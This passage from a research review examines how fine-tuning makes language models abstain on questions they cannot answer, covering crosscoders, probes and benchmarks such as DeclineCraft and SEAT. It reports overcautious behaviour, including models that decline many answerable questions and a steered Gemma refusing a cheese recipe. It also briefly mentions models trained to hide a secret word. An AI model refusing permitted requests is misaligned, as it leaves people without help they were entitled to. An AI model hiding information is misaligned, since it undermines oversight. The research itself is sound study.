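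The 134 latents are about 0.2% of Gemma's dictionary, while 85% of the dictionary consists of latents with similar lengths in both models. At this layer, chat fine-tuning seems to have added little to what the base model already represented. But the few additions include several that concern information the model lacks or has reason to doubt:

| Latent | Active when | Ratio ν |
|---|---|---|
| 14350 | The user states something false | 0.33 |
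| 62019 | The user states something false, mainly at the markers that separate turns | 0.22 |
| 58070 | The request leaves out necessary information | 0.38 |
| 6583 | The model has no access to the information | 0.25 |

(These ratios compare the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models. The ratios for the part it could not reconstruct were all close to zero.)

Latent 6583, which the researchers label "knowledge boundaries", is the most relevant to abstention. It is strongly active when a user asks for the current gold price, but inactive when asked what determines the current gold price. It is also active on a question about how the Giants played yesterday, but inactive on "Who are the Giants?", so it is not just responding to the word "current" or to the name of a team.

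These examples are about live information, which no model could have learned in training. To recognise them, a model must identify the kind of question, whether or not it can recall facts about the Giants. So the latent may not be involved when Gemma abstains on an unfamiliar name. However, Gemma's steered response about Leo Barnhorst also gave a lack of real-time information as its reason, although his birthplace does not change. Perhaps fine-tuning connected several kinds of missing knowledge to the same explanation. Researchers could check this by measuring latent 6583 on questions about unknown players, with and without the unknown-entity direction.

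### Whether the new latents matter

To test whether chat-only latents affect the model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues built hybrid activations. They added the contributions of selected latents, along their chat directions, to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents account for what fine-tuning changed, the resulting predictions should be close to the chat model's. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 512 conversations.

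They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder and compared the two halves. For nine tokens near the start of the response, the more chat-specific half reduced the gap between the models by 50% and the other half by only 6%. A model usually commits to abstaining at the beginning of a response, so these latents are at least active where that happens. Over whole responses, the latents failed to capture much of the difference between the models. Using all of them reduced the gap by 59%, and using only the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more.

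However, this test covers about 1,600 latents at a time, so it gives little evidence about any one of them. The researchers also steered with individual latents, but the published examples concern safety refusal. When they asked "How do I make cheese?" and added the direction of a latent for harmful requests, Gemma wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and then described the process anyway. The latents for false and missing information have plausible labels, but it is still uncertain whether the model relies on them when it abstains.

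It is also unclear how new the latents are. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations at these markers alone closed the gap about as well as the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Pretraining does little to teach a base model to store information at such markers, so a concept it already represents elsewhere could look new because fine-tuning moved it to the markers.

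Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. In their original crosscoder, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so fine-tuning may have kept the direction and changed what activates it.

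### New features from old parts

The steering results suggest that abstention relies on a direction from pre-training, while the crosscoder results suggest that fine-tuning created new features. Both can be true if fine-tuning builds new features from existing signals.

The ratios of the four latents in Gemma are compatible with this. Suppose that whenever a latent is active, the base model's activation contains an old component s, and the chat model's activation contains s plus a new component n at a right angle to it. If the latent's chat direction is s + n, then β_chat is 1 and

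ν = β_base = (s + n)·s / ‖s + n‖² = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

The ratio is then the old component's share of the squared length. The knowledge-boundary latent has a ratio of 0.25, which would mean that the new component is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the old one. But the ratio would also be 0.25 if the base model already had the complete feature and used it on only a quarter of the inputs. Chance overlap with unrelated features can also raise the ratio. The ratio therefore suggests that these latents have precursors in the base model, but it doesn't show what the precursors are.

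The best evidence that fine-tuning assembles existing features comes from safety refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers traced which features activate a general "harmful request" feature. Many of them represent particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and are active mostly in the kind of text used for pre-training, whereas the general feature is active mostly in conversations with the Assistant. The researchers infer that Claude learned many separate categories of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then combined them into one feature that triggers refusal.

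This is an inference from the finished model, because the researchers did not compare it with Claude's base model. They did find very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pre-training text. But such text rarely contains an assistant declining a request, so a dictionary trained on it might miss these features even if the model had them.

Abstention could work in the same way. A base model may have separate signals for unfamiliar names, passages that lack the answer, and events too recent for it to know about. Fine-tuning could combine these signals into something like Claude's "can't answer" features, which are active in several of these situations. Removing the unknown-entity direction would then remove one of the inputs and so reduce abstention, as it did in Gemma. The combination would still appear as new in a crosscoder.

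On this account, removing the unknown-entity direction should make Gemma answer more questions about unknown players but still abstain when asked for the current gold price. If both kinds of abstention depended on a single general signal from pre-training, both should become rarer. But two unrelated mechanisms, one for names and another for live information, should also produce the result that assembly predicts. To rule out unrelated mechanisms, researchers would have to find a feature that both kinds of question activate and show that disabling it reduces both kinds of abstention.

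### An early test with stated confidence

Some earlier evidence comes from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 to add a confidence, such as "61%", to its answers to arithmetic questions. The training set had about 10,000 questions, mostly on addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

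They wanted to know whether GPT-3 was drawing on something it already represented or had learned simple rules, such as that large numbers make a question harder. They therefore trained two alternatives on the same kinds of question. One was a classifier that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The other was a linear probe on GPT-3's embedding of the question and answer. The scores are mean squared errors between the predicted probability and the actual result, in percent, so lower is better:

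| Method | Questions with several answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Simple features | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |

For multiplication and division, both the fine-tuned model and the probe did better than the simple features. For questions with several answers, the fine-tuned model did only 0.7 points better than the simple features, and the probe did worse. The 0.7-point gain is doubtful because the study's main results list a score of 22.0 for the fine-tuned model on these questions, in apparently the same set-up.

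The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to measure similarity in meaning, so the probe did not use the original model's embeddings. Lin and colleagues expect similar results from the original model and call their evidence for existing features "tentative".

A different experiment did use the original model, with 50 examples of questions, answers and confidences in the prompt. GPT-3 was then almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. None of its weights had changed, so it must already have been able to compute useful confidence estimates. But those estimates may not have been about its own knowledge. Each training question was labelled with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so an easy product like 10 × 10 could receive a low confidence because most products of two-digit numbers are hard. A model could match such labels by judging how hard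 that type of question usually is, without any sign of whether it knew the particular answer.

Stated confidence also comes after the answer and can take it into account, unlike an abstention in the model's first words.

### The missing comparison

The chat models in these studies learned many things besides abstention, so a difference between base and chat versions can have many causes. It would be better to fine-tune one base model on abstention examples alone and compare the result with the original. No published study seems to have done this yet.

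Son and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They studied three instruction-tuned models and a version of each that was trained further to decline. But they kept only prompts to which all six models responded as intended, which excludes every question where the further training turned a wrong answer into an abstention. Those questions would show what the training changed. Because the three starting models were already instruction-tuned, they may also have learned to connect missing knowledge with abstention before the study began.

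A crosscoder might not detect the effects of such narrow training. When Minder and colleagues compared a tuned Gemma model with a version trained further on medical texts, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to the medical model. It also found none specific to a reasoning model after additional reinforcement learning. These kinds of training may only adjust existing features, but Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders miss small changes, because rarely active features contribute little to the reconstruction error and training favors common features that both models share.

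Their version adds a second training goal, predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that can be used in that prediction. They applied it to ten models with narrow fine-tuning, including some trained to believe false facts and one trained to hide a secret word. They found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. None of the ten models had learned to abstain, but the method would suit a model trained with R-Tuning.

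Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model with each latent they find, to test whether it could already produce the behaviour. This step would also be valuable for abstention, even if the base model never writes "I don't know" on its own. Researchers could measure the probability it gives to those words after a question about Leo Barnhorst, with and without steering along the unknown-entity direction, and repeat the measurement at intervals during abstention fine-tuning. If the direction has no effect at first but gains one while the signal stays the same, training has built the connection that the reuse account describes.

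## How far fine-tuned abstention can generalise

Zhang and colleagues concluded from R-Tuning that abstention carries over from one task to another. For any new kind of question, that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model has an internal signal that separates the questions of this kind it can answer from those it cannot.
2. The signal has the same form there as on the training questions. It lies along the same direction, and the same cut-off divides high values from low ones.
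3. Fine-tuning connected abstention to this signal and not to a cue that happened to accompany it in the training data.
4. The connection still works in the format of the new questions, for example when the prompt contains documents or the model reasons before it answers.

If all four conditions hold, abstention should generalise. If one fails, the model will fall back on its default, either declining questions it could have answered or guessing.

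### A signal for the new question, in the same form

Base models have usable signals for short factual questions, but these signals are weaker elsewhere. The correctness direction learned from trivia was no better than guessing on GSM8K, and Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe reached only 0.69 on associated hallucinations, in which a model draws on a real but misleading association.

The subject of a question doesn't determine whether a model has a signal. In maths, a model can have a strong signal that a problem omits necessary information, such as a price, but a poor signal that it will get a complete problem wrong. Li and Gu trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, to separate solvable maths problems from ones with necessary information missing, and the average AUROC over all 36 layers was 0.957.

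A tuned model can abstain wrongly on a new kind of question even if its internal signal still separates known answers from unknown ones, because the signal's values may have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model abstains whenever the signal is above 0, and that in training the signal was 1 for unknown answers and −1 for known ones. On the new questions, the signal's direction has rotated so that only 80% of the gap remains, and the longer wording adds 1 to every value. Unknown answers now score 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and known answers −0.8 + 1 = 0.2. The signal still ranks the questions correctly, but the model abstains on all of them because both values are above 0.

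The answerability direction of Lavi and colleagues and the correctness direction learned from trivia similarly lost accuracy on some new datasets because the old cut-off no longer fitted. Researchers can reset a probe's cut-off for each dataset, but a tuned model uses the cut-off its training produced.

Li and Gu have some evidence that the form stays the same across similar problems. If two sets of questions share a signal, training on either should change the weights in a similar way. The gradient from their one training problem, about the cost of a payphone call, had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the gradient from a batch of other unanswerable maths problems, and 0.91 in the last twelve layers. However, the gradient from a version of the payphone problem with the missing rate restored had a similarity of 0.52 with the batch gradient, so part of the similarity does not come from missing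 information.

### Fine-tuning on two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues tested what a model learns when all the errors in its training data are of one kind. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-3-8B on 2,000 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For the 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, the target was its original answer. The other 1,000 were unassociated hallucinations, in which the model had recalled almost nothing about the person, and the target was one of ten stock sentences for declining to answer. They trained a second copy in the same way on 1,000 associated hallucinations. Training took one pass through the data and used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here of rank 8.

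They then tested both copies on 200 questions of each type and counted a response as an abstention if it matched one of the ten sentences. The copy trained on unassociated hallucinations abstained on 82% of new ones. It also abstained on 28% of associated hallucinations and on 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The last two rates are nearly equal, at 56 and 59 questions out of 200. With samples of this size, the true difference could be from about −10 to +7 points, but the model clearly did little to separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. It had learned to abstain when it recalled little rather than when it was wrong, and it applied this rule so loosely that it gave up nearly a third of its correct answers.

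The copy trained on associated hallucinations abstained on only 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. How well it discriminates depends on how often it abstains on correct answers. If it used everything the last-token probe could find, it would abstain on about 13% of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues found similar patterns in Mistral-7B.

They attribute the contrast to the geometry of the activations. Unassociated hallucinations lie close together, so the model can learn one pattern that covers them, whereas associated hallucinations are scattered. The greater obstacle is probably that associated hallucinations overlap with correct answers, because a linear boundary can separate even scattered groups if their averages differ enough along one direction.

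The training may also have been too short. The rates of 82% and 29.5% correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, while the last-token probe, trained on the same number of examples, had an AUROC of 0.93, or a d′ of about 2.1. The tuned model therefore used less of the available information than a simple classifier did, even for the easy errors. More data, more passes or a different learning rate might improve all the results, but would be less likely to remove the contrast between the two kinds of error, since the same training method worked much better for one than for the other.

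The way the model chooses its words could also matter, because the researchers always took the most probable next token. If a model gives abstention a total probability of 50% but spreads it over several opening words, the first token of a confident answer can still be the most probable. Associated hallucinations tend to be confident, so the model would abstain on fewer of them. But then the copy trained on associated hallucinations should abstain more readily on unassociated ones, where its answers are less confident. Instead, it abstained on fewer of them.

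The labels better explain that result. A hallucination was labelled "associated" only if it depended on the person's name more strongly than the average correct answer did. A model trained to abstain on such cases might partly learn to abstain when recall is strong, and would then abstain less when recall is weak.

It is also unclear whether the first copy used an internal signal of recall or only the fame of the name. A person's monthly Wikipedia page views alone detected unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87 and associated ones with 0.48. These values correspond to d′ of about 1.6 and roughly zero, almost the same as the tuned model's results, so a model that only estimated how famous a name is could have produced the same pattern. Testing the model on obscure people about whom it is right and famous people about whom it recalls nothing would distinguish the two explanations.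 The experiment also does not show what changed inside the model, because it measured abstention rates and did not compare activations.

Ordinary abstention training mixes associated and unassociated hallucinations, which may make it less effective. When Cheang and colleagues trained their probes on mixed errors, the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Labels based on how much sampled answers vary, as in one variant of R-Tuning, would not solve the problem. Consistency across five sampled answers detected unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.84 but associated ones with only 0.62, so many associated hallucinations would be labelled as certain knowledge.

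### One problem, many subjects

Li and Gu's results look much more favourable. Ten training steps on the payphone problem raised Qwen3-4B's rate of valid abstention from 47% to 86% on 404 unanswerable questions in maths, history and science. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate nearly tripled to 72.5%.

Mathematical vocabulary can't have been the cue. Li and Gu also trained the model on five short scenarios without digits or mathematical terms, such as a decision about a policy with necessary information missing. Accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions combined rose from 66.9% to an average of 80.7%, compared with 86.6% after training on the payphone problem. Training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised it to 83.2%.

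The internal measurements fit the reuse account. Probes trained before the fine-tuning worked equally well afterwards, with an average AUROC of 0.955, and the activations hardly changed. But the model became less likely to give an unsupported answer when its reasoning had identified the missing information. A judge marked these cases after reading only the question and the model's reasoning. Before training, they made up nearly four in five unanswerable questions, and the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of them. That rate fell to 15.2% after two training steps, 8.6% after five and 4.5% after ten.

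However, the training may have generalised broadly because the model learned to follow a general instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions, even when the instruction was no longer in the prompt. The model already applied the instruction to history and science when it was in the prompt. Training on the payphone problem only had to make the model behave the same way without the instruction, which is easier than inferring a general rule from examples.

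A comparison with the prompted model supports this reading. The d′ values below follow from the two abstention rates:

| Qwen3-4B | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 0.0% | about 2.9 |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% | 3.2 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2.9 |

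(The first value counts half a needless abstention, since a rate of exactly zero would make d′ infinite.)

The values are imprecise because they depend on between 0 and 11 needless abstentions among 340 answerable questions, but they provide no evidence that training improved discrimination. The model already separated the two kinds of question very well, and training mainly made it abstain more readily. This helps when a model has a good signal and does not use it, but it would not help with associated hallucinations, where the signal is poor.

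With longer training on one problem, needless abstention also gradually rose on difficult GPQA questions, where, according to Li and Gu, a gap in the model's knowledge resembles a gap in the question. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four steps and fell to 73.1% after ten.

### New formats

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about a stated period, each with a long document. One unanswerable question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after a divorce in 1965. They then tested abstention on HellaSwag and MMLU, which are multiple-choice, and on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on the easier part of TimeQA:

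| Test set | Unanswerable questions declined, before and after | Answerable questions declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3%, 14% | 44, 134 |
| MMLU | 7%, 17% | 60, 92 |
| SQuAD | 13%, 69% | 19, 330 |

The largest change came on SQuAD, whose format is closest to that of the training data. On the multiple-choice questions, the model became somewhat more selective about when it abstained. The share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions rose from 14% to 20% on HellaSwag and from 22% to 31% on MMLU. But it still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions in both. These test sets also differ from TimeQA in subject, so format may not fully explain the differences in results.

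Reinforcement learning moved a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the opposite direction. It declined 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions before training and 11 after. The reward helps explain this. A correct abstention earned 1 point and a perfect answer 2, and only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so always abstaining would have averaged only 0.124 points. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, which raised that average to 0.5, the model abstained on everything, which, like almost never abstaining, requires no signal of missing knowledge.

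Reasoning before answering also changes the format. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on.

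That comparison changes the weights as well as the format. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) kept the weights fixed and switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. Its benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides, concern additions to the game that the available documents do not cover, so the right response is to say that the information is missing.

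Without documents, switching reasoning on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item exists, and the rest became attempted answers. The weights, and therefore the knowledge stored in them, were the same in both conditions, so reasoning changed whether a lack of knowledge led to abstention. When the models received documents, reasoning made almost no difference on average, although correct abstention rose in the Qwen3 family and fell in most others. Denials still occurred. With documents and reasoning, Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points.

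*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) suggests why the connection might be fragile. In every instruction-tuned model it examined, the components that promote abstention acted after those that promote an answer, and often failed to reverse the decision. If this is the reason, a format that strengthens the early push towards answering could overwhelm a connection that worked in training. The analysis covers the moment before the response begins, so it doesn't show what happens during a long chain of reasoning.

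### Better judgement or more caution

As An and colleagues note, abstention fine-tuning can leave a model too cautious or still too ready to guess. DeclineCraft includes three models whose developers had fine-tuned them to abstain. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, learned to answer only from retrieved documents. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained the third, *Abstain-R1*, on 4,600 worked examples from several subjects, then with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Their reward gives full marks for an abstention only if the model also identifies what is missing, and takes away a point when it abstains on a solvable problem.

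Each model received five passages per question. The d′ values again follow from the two rates:

| Model | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B, trained from it | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B, trained from it | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |
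| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B, trained from it | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |

(The two approximate rates are each model's overall accuracy divided by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.)

Trust-Align 3B attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, while every model that had not been specially tuned attempted at least 78.7%. On a test with only unanswerable questions, Trust-Align 3B would have looked very successful. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, but does not let them do better at both.

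Their trade-off curve combines the best results of many models, so a tuned model can move along it while its own discrimination improves or worsens. The d′ estimates are lower for both Trust-Align models than for the models they were tuned from, which indicates worse discrimination, and somewhat higher for Abstain-R1 than for its original model. The penalty for needless abstention may have helped Abstain-R1. These estimates assume normally distributed scores, which matters more when the rates are as far apart as Trust-Align's.

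Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions. Its starting model's accuracy was 43.2% on these questions, compared with 49.1% on all the answerable questions. If abstention had followed a good signal of what the model could answer, accuracy on the declined questions would be far lower. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 3B was hardly more accurate than its starting model (52.2% against 50.3%).

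Different rules explain some of this. Trust-Align learned to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. But the search system found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that judged the passages reliably would have attempted about that many, even without using its memory. Either the learned link between missing text and abstention failed on these documents, or the model had learned to abstain in response to something else.

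Part of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt, which raised the starting model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% without any training. A comparison that changed both the prompt and the weights would therefore overstate the effect of fine-tuning.

Surface wording is unlikely to explain the abstentions. Thakur and colleagues removed words that appear in the titles of the game's wiki pages, and a classifier given only the remaining words could barely separate the two kinds of question (AUROC 0.57). With the item names included, it reached 0.80.

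Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose the Refusal Index, a single measure meant to be unaffected by how cautious a model is. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They can't estimate either probability from a single response, so they run the model twice. The model may abstain in the first run but must answer the questions it declined in the second, which shows how many it would have got wrong.

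They then assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for abstaining and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The index is

RI = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines half of the questions and would get half of all the questions wrong. The share of questions it both declines and would get wrong is then ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If that share is 25%, as expected by chance, ρ and the index are both zero. If it is 40%, ρ is about 0.81 and the index is about 0.80.

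To test the index, Pan and colleagues used prompts that made five models more or less willing to abstain. The index's average relative change was only 0.07, but this understates how much it moved because increases and decreases cancelled out. Ignoring the signs, the average was 0.18, still much less than the 0.54 for the F-score, a common measure that combines accuracy with the share of questions answered. Across 16 models, the index depended more on model family than on size. It also fell when the prompt contained text without the correct answer, which also suggests that abstention is sensitive to format.

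Like d′, the index should stay about the same if fine-tuning only shifts the threshold, so it could help distinguish that account from the others.

### What reuse predicts for four kinds of question

Suppose a developer applies R-Tuning to a base model using short factual questions about people, and the training connects abstention to a signal the model already has.

Abstention should then carry over most easily to other unfamiliar entities, such as films and songs. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that work for several types of entity, and the format of the questions stays the same. The likely exceptions are new things with familiar-looking names. "Copper horse armour", for example, combines three common words, and the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B was inactive on nearly half of the new song titles. In DeclineCraft, models given no documents correctly abstained on 17% of the questions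 about new items and denied the premise in another 32% of responses. A signal of unfamiliarity may also have contributed to these denials, leading the models to reject the premise when they should have abstained.

When a model knows an entity but lacks the fact asked for, the prediction depends on which signal the training reused. If it reused familiarity, the model should abstain about equally often on questions about Andrej Karpathy that it can and cannot answer, but if it reused a correctness signal, the model should abstain more often on the ones it would get wrong. The fine-tuned LLaMA of Cheang and colleagues behaved as if it could use only familiarity or recall. Familiar context around a question may also suppress abstention. Each DeclineCraft question begins with a scene from the game, such as riding a horse across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed these scenes, correct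 abstention rose in all ten models, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. Removing a scene also changed which passages the system retrieved, so familiarity may not be the only cause.

In simple arithmetic, the trivia direction often ranks questions correctly but has the wrong cut-off. A model tuned on trivia should therefore give "I don't know" a higher probability on the sums it will get wrong, but abstain on far too many or far too few. Adding a few arithmetic examples to the training data should correct this if the signal is shared, and would help much less if it is not. For multi-step problems, training on trivia should do little to improve abstention in the first words of a response, because the signal is weak or absent at that point.

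Training a model to abstain when it doesn't recall an answer should transfer poorly to cases where a passage lacks the answer, because what the passage contains doesn't depend on what the model recalls. The tuned model might decline a question about the unfamiliar Greenleaf Cafe even though the passage answers it, and answer a question about Norman architecture even though the passage doesn't. Training on missing information should transfer better to other cases of missing information, as it did from the payphone problem to history and from TimeQA to SQuAD. If a model may use both its memory and a document, training on either condition alone doesn't teach it to handle the two together, so the training data would need all four cases: answers found in both places, only in the document, only in memory, and in neither.

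## Training that weakens or strengthens the link between signal and abstention

If abstention depends on a link between a signal of missing knowledge and the words "I don't know", further training should be able to weaken or strengthen that link. In the simplest form of reuse, a layer pushes the model towards abstaining by η(k·x), where k·x is the strength of the signal and η is the strength of the link. One step of gradient descent then changes η by roughly

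Δη = λe(k·x)

Here λ is a positive step size, and e is positive if the training example calls for more abstention and negative if it calls for less. Let k·x be positive when the model doesn't know the answer and negative when it does. The link then grows stronger when the model learns to abstain on a question it can't answer or to answer one it can. It grows weaker when the model learns to state a fact it did not know.

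The same formula applies to a surface cue that accompanies missing knowledge in the training data, with the cue's direction in place of k. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show which link the training altered. To test whether fine-tuning reuses a knowledge signal, a study must also measure internal signals.

### Learning new facts

*SEAT* examines the damaging case. The researchers taught new facts to Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models that already abstained on questions about unknown subjects. One training set had 400 questions about contracts between invented companies, another had 4,000 questions about invented authors, and a third covered news from the first half of 2025. Afterwards the researchers asked 187 questions about other invented subjects, such as a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it admitted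 a lack of knowledge and referred to what the question was about. These are the abstention rates for Llama:

| Training method | After learning contracts | After learning authors | After learning news |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Replay (with abstention examples mixed in) | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| Sparse, entity-aware tuning | 95% | 98% | 98% |

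Every method in the table taught the model the new facts almost perfectly, but ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention. For example, after learning one set of contracts, the fully tuned model gave a made-up street address when asked about a contract it had never seen. R-Tuning probably failed because the version in this comparison keeps the correct answer to every question and only adds a phrase expressing uncertainty. The model therefore still learns to answer questions about unfamiliar companies.

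The remedy in the last row has two parts. The first is sparse updating, in which the researchers freeze a random 80% of the weights and train the rest. This limits how far the activations can move. For the second part, they copy each training question and replace the name in it with a random one. The tuned model must learn the original fact but respond to the altered question as the original chat model would:

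L = L_facts + γ KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned)

L_facts is the usual training loss on the new facts. The second term measures how much the tuned model's next-word probabilities on the altered questions differ from the original model's. γ sets the weight of this term and was 1 in all experiments.

The altered questions work like the conflicting cases in the toy example of a surface cue. Without them, the model can fit the data by always answering questions about contracts. The altered questions rule this out by requiring it to abstain on questions about a company with a random name while still answering those about the company it has learned about. On Llama, after training on contracts, the altered questions alone preserved 63% abstention, sparse updating alone 81%, and the two together 95%.

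Which weights were frozen mattered less with the altered questions. With sparse updating alone, freezing the weights most important for abstention raised the result from 81% to 91%, but the researchers had estimated importance on the same 187 questions they used for the test. With the altered questions, all three ways of choosing the weights gave 94% or 95%.

Most of the 187 questions contain obvious clues, such as the word "imaginary" or an unpronounceable name. In a harder test, the researchers trained one model on contracts and tested it on authors, and trained another on authors and tested it on contracts. Both models still abstained on 91 to 96% of questions. They also recalled 99% of well-known facts, so they had not simply become more cautious.

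### A lost signal or a lost link

*SEAT* also plotted activations from Llama's final layer at the last token of each question. In the original model, activations for questions about well-known facts were separate from those for questions about invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, activations for the author questions mixed with those for the well-known facts, although the model had not learned about the authors. With sparse, entity-aware tuning, the two groups stayed separate.

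The researchers support their explanation, that fine-tuning shifts the activations too far, with an inequality:

change in abstention ≤ C · average of ‖h_tuned − h_original‖

Here h is the activation vector in the final layer, and C is a constant that depends on how the model converts h into word scores. The inequality is correct, but it would hold whatever caused the damage, because h determines the model's next word. A model that switches from abstaining to answering must have a different h, even if the signal of missing knowledge is intact in earlier layers.

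The plots have a similar problem, because at the last token of the final layer they mostly show what the model is about to say. The researchers also published plots for earlier layers, which are closer to the signal but still show only a few directions. The researchers chose these directions by how much the 187 unanswerable questions vary along them. A signal with nearly the same value on all of those questions would contribute little to these directions, even if it perfectly separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

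*SEAT* therefore measured internal activity but not in a way that separates the signal from its link to abstention. A probe could do this. Researchers would train it on the original model to separate known from unknown names, reading the middle layers at the last token of each name. They would then apply it to the damaged model, using names that appeared in neither training set, and also train a new probe there:

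| Probe from the original model | New probe on the damaged model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survives, and its link to abstention has weakened |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved, so later layers may no longer read it |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, at least in a form that a linear probe can find |

The known and unknown names would have to look alike, because a probe could separate ordinary names from random letters in any model. Researchers could then copy the original model's activations at the name into the damaged model. If abstention returns, the damage is in the signal, before that point. If it doesn't, the later layers no longer respond to the signal.

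An earlier result makes the first row plausible. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia paragraphs, its answers about other entities became worse while their probe's scores hardly changed. However, training on questions about invented companies could weaken the signal more directly. To learn these facts, a model has to start treating some strange names as familiar, and without the altered questions, nothing in the training discourages it from treating all strange names that way.

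### Unknown facts in ordinary training data

The human-written responses that developers use to train assistants can cause the same damage as invented companies, because they also contain facts that the model never learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed such facts from 3,468 conversations, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the edited conversations.

Recall Rewrite uses a second model to split each response into separate claims and write five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. The second model then removes the unknown claims from the response, or replaces the response with an abstention if too little is left. For example, one response stated that dark matter makes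 up 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% every time, so the rewritten response omits the 85% figure, although it is correct.

In the most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, and varied only the share of known claims in the answers:

| Known claims in the training answers | Abstentions on 500 varied entities | Abstentions on 500 requests for a biography |
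|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 |
| 50% | 45 | 13 |
| 0% | 22 | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, yet the first abstained on biographies more than fifty times as often as the last. The formula for η predicts this difference. An answer full of unknown claims trains the model to keep answering while the signal of missing knowledge is active, which cancels the effect of the abstention examples. Answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, and the experiment covers only one base model.

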